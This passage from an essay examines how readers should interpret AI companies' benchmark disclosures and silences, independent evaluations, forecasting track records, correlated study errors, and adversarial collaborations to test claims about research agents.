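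The reasoning is much weaker if readers don't know whether the company ran the test. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examined why managers hold back information that wouldn't help a competitor, and one reason is that investors can't tell whether the managers have it. To see how much this matters, imagine a benchmark on which every score from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Readers think there is a probability *q* that the company ran it, and the company publishes its score only if that will improve their opinion of the model. The company will then publish any score above a threshold *t*, which is also the average score that readers should infer from silence. The low scores it withholds must balance the average score of 50 for models it never tested:

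*q* × *t*²/200 = (1 − *q*) × (50 − *t*)

If readers are certain that the company ran the test, *t* is 0, as with the unlabeled box. If they think there is a 90% chance that it did, they should expect an average score of 24 when the company reports nothing. At 50%, they should expect 41, which is only slightly lower than if they knew nothing. A missing result is therefore more suspicious on a benchmark the company usually reports, because readers can be more confident that it ran the test.

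A company's silence is also weaker evidence when it has other reasons not to publish. Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence, for example, may have had nothing to do with how strong the evidence was. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that only four of 13 companies tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. It suggests that reporting risks could expose companies to lawsuits. Since most companies don't report such results at release, one company's failure to do so is weak evidence about its model.

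For some capabilities, it isn't clear which result is bad news. A company that says nothing about its model's hacking ability may have found that the model is poor at hacking or alarmingly good at it. Even clearly good results can go unpublished. Theodore To (2005) shows that a strong candidate may keep quiet about a modest achievement because mediocre candidates are the most eager to mention it. The leading AI companies may leave out an easy benchmark for the same reason.

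Grossman's argument also applies only to claims that buyers can easily verify. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond with a doctor's boast of being the world's best at treating ulcers, which is too vague to check. Many headline claims about AI models are also too vague to check. A seller who can't prove quality can still offer a warranty against some visible failure, and Grossman argues that buyers should be suspicious of a seller who offers less than full cover. An AI company could similarly promise refunds if an independent score fell well below its own.

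Readers are less suspicious than the theory assumes. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) found in laboratory experiments that people disclosed private information when it was favorable and withheld it when it wasn't. Many recipients weren't skeptical enough about what they hadn't been told, unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of launch posts seldom get such feedback because nobody tells them later what the company left out.

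When an outside evaluator tests a model and publishes no criticism, the silence is also ambiguous. The evaluator may have found nothing wrong, or the company may have refused permission to publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined the safety policies of 12 companies and found that none had committed to letting outside evaluators report without interference or suppression. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers an arrangement in which the public learns that a review took place but not what it found. Companies would accept this more readily, but news of such a review would give readers almost no evidence about the model.

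### Whether to trust outsiders by default

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that people outside AI companies had not predicted progress better than people inside them. This is one reason not to skip the weighing and believe whoever has no financial interest, as many people do. The general public underestimated progress the most, along with superforecasters (the people with the best records of predicting world events). AI experts did better but still expected too little. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. According to Todd, a reader who expected the leaders' predictions for the next six months to come true in six to 18 months would have done quite well.

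Some of the forecasts were far too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed that by July. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted a top score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of the year, but models reached 94% by September.

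In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median respondent didn't expect AI to solve an open math problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. Todd wrote in October 2026 that AI seemed to have solved one of them the month before, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November, settled another. The median forecast was about 28 years too late, even though the respondents had plenty of expertise.

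AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is less flattering to company leaders. By mid-August it had settled five forecasts, and only one had come true. The misses included predictions by Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. But five is a tiny sample, and the site picks the loudest predictions. It also counts a forecast that comes true late as a miss. One of the misses was a prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. By June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the new code at Anthropic, though Anthropic is not a typical employer. Leaders whose forecasts are often late but seldom far off would do badly in the ledger but well in Todd's comparison.

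Todd's comparison has weaknesses too. It covers a period of unusually fast progress, when anyone who guessed high would have looked accurate. The cautious forecasters were right about the wider economy, where AI hasn't yet had large effects on growth or employment. Forecasting is also different from measuring. The superforecasters who misjudged the pace of progress didn't run Epoch AI's benchmarks, and a chief executive who forecasts well may still approve a misleading table of scores.

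The track records are therefore a good reason not to dismiss insiders' claims about the pace of progress, but a much weaker reason to prefer a company's score to an outsider's.

Too much caution also leads to worse decisions. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people could delegate decisions to AI systems, some of them poor. In one version, participants had full information about each system's quality. They avoided the poor systems, but they delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and did about 20% worse than if they had delegated everything. In other versions, participants saw a system's accuracy score but not how well it would generalize. This partial information improved their choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems. A company's incomplete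 figures can be useful in the same way, as long as they are accurate.

### When a second study adds little

Two studies count as two pieces of evidence only to the extent that they can go wrong separately. In the yes-or-no illustration, a second team might also test the model and see it fail. If its test were as informative as the first and fully independent of it, the probability that the claim is true would fall from 21% to 8%. But if the second team used the same unsuitable scaffold, it would probably see a failure even if the claim were true. If the probability of this second failure were 0.9 when the claim is true and 0.98 when it is false, the estimate would fall only to 20%.

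The same applies to scores. If *n* studies are equally precise and each pair has a correlation of *ρ* between their errors, the standard error of their average is that of a single study multiplied by:

√((1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) / *n*)

Averaging two equally precise studies with independent errors gives a standard error 29% lower than one study's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the reduction is only 5%, and adding more studies with the same correlation can't bring it above 11%. The standard error of 3.1 for the combined scores of 90 and 82 is correct only if the errors are independent. If both parties used the same small set of questions, and this gave their errors a covariance of 9, the standard error would be 3.7.

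Shared errors are common in AI research. METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress shares any errors in Anthropic's own test scores, and a rerun of a leaked benchmark will be inflated much as the company's result was. News articles about the same system card all count as one source.

Repeating the same test is the better way to check whether the company counted correctly, but readers will learn more about what the model can do in general from a different test, run by people with different methods.

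### Settling a dispute with a joint test

Rival companies may not expose one another's exaggerations. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, analyze when competition brings out all the relevant facts. If readers are well informed and suspicious enough, competition may not be necessary. If they aren't, competition generally isn't enough unless the competitors' interests are sufficiently opposed.

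OpenAI and Anthropic each want their own model to look better, so each has a reason to publish a benchmark that the other left out. Their interests conflict less on whether AI is close to automating research, since investors who believe it is may put money into both companies. People known for doubting that claim, such as the Princeton researchers who ran the shadow evaluations, are a better check on it than a rival company.

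In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand on what each possible result would mean. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the idea as an alternative to angry exchanges of papers. For research agents, the company could choose the model and scaffold, and the skeptics could choose the research questions from unpublished papers. Human researchers would attempt the same questions with the same time and budget, and graders would judge all the papers without knowing which ones AI had written. This would address two weaknesses of the shadow evaluations, which lacked a human comparison and used graders who knew the papers came from AI.

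Both sides would also have to state their predictions as numbers. If the company expected the agents to succeed on 50% of projects and the skeptics expected 10%, they could run 20 projects and agree that six or more successes would favor the company. The agents would fall short of six about 2% of the time if the company were right, and reach six about 1% of the time if the skeptics were right. At the Princeton team's budget of $3,000 per project, the model credits would cost $60,000. The experiments would cost more on top of that, and the work would take many days of experts' time.

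Writing down predictions might also show that the two sides hardly disagree. If one expected 30% and the other 20%, they would need about 110 projects for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and might decide the test wasn't worth running.

The two sides would need to agree before the first run to publish the result whichever way it came out. The options in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* range from disclosing nothing to detailed and continuing public reports, but if the result of a joint test could be withheld, readers would again have to interpret silence. The skeptics would also need protection against losing access to the model if they embarrassed the company. The paper mentions a proposal for legal and technical safe harbors, under which companies couldn't suspend or sue people who test their models in good faith.

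Such a test could show how often agents succeed at six-day projects, but not how much of AI research consists of them. The two sides might therefore accept the result and still disagree about how soon AI will automate the field. A newer model might also come out before the graders finish. The organizers could reduce that problem by collecting the unpublished papers and human attempts first and testing the newest model last.
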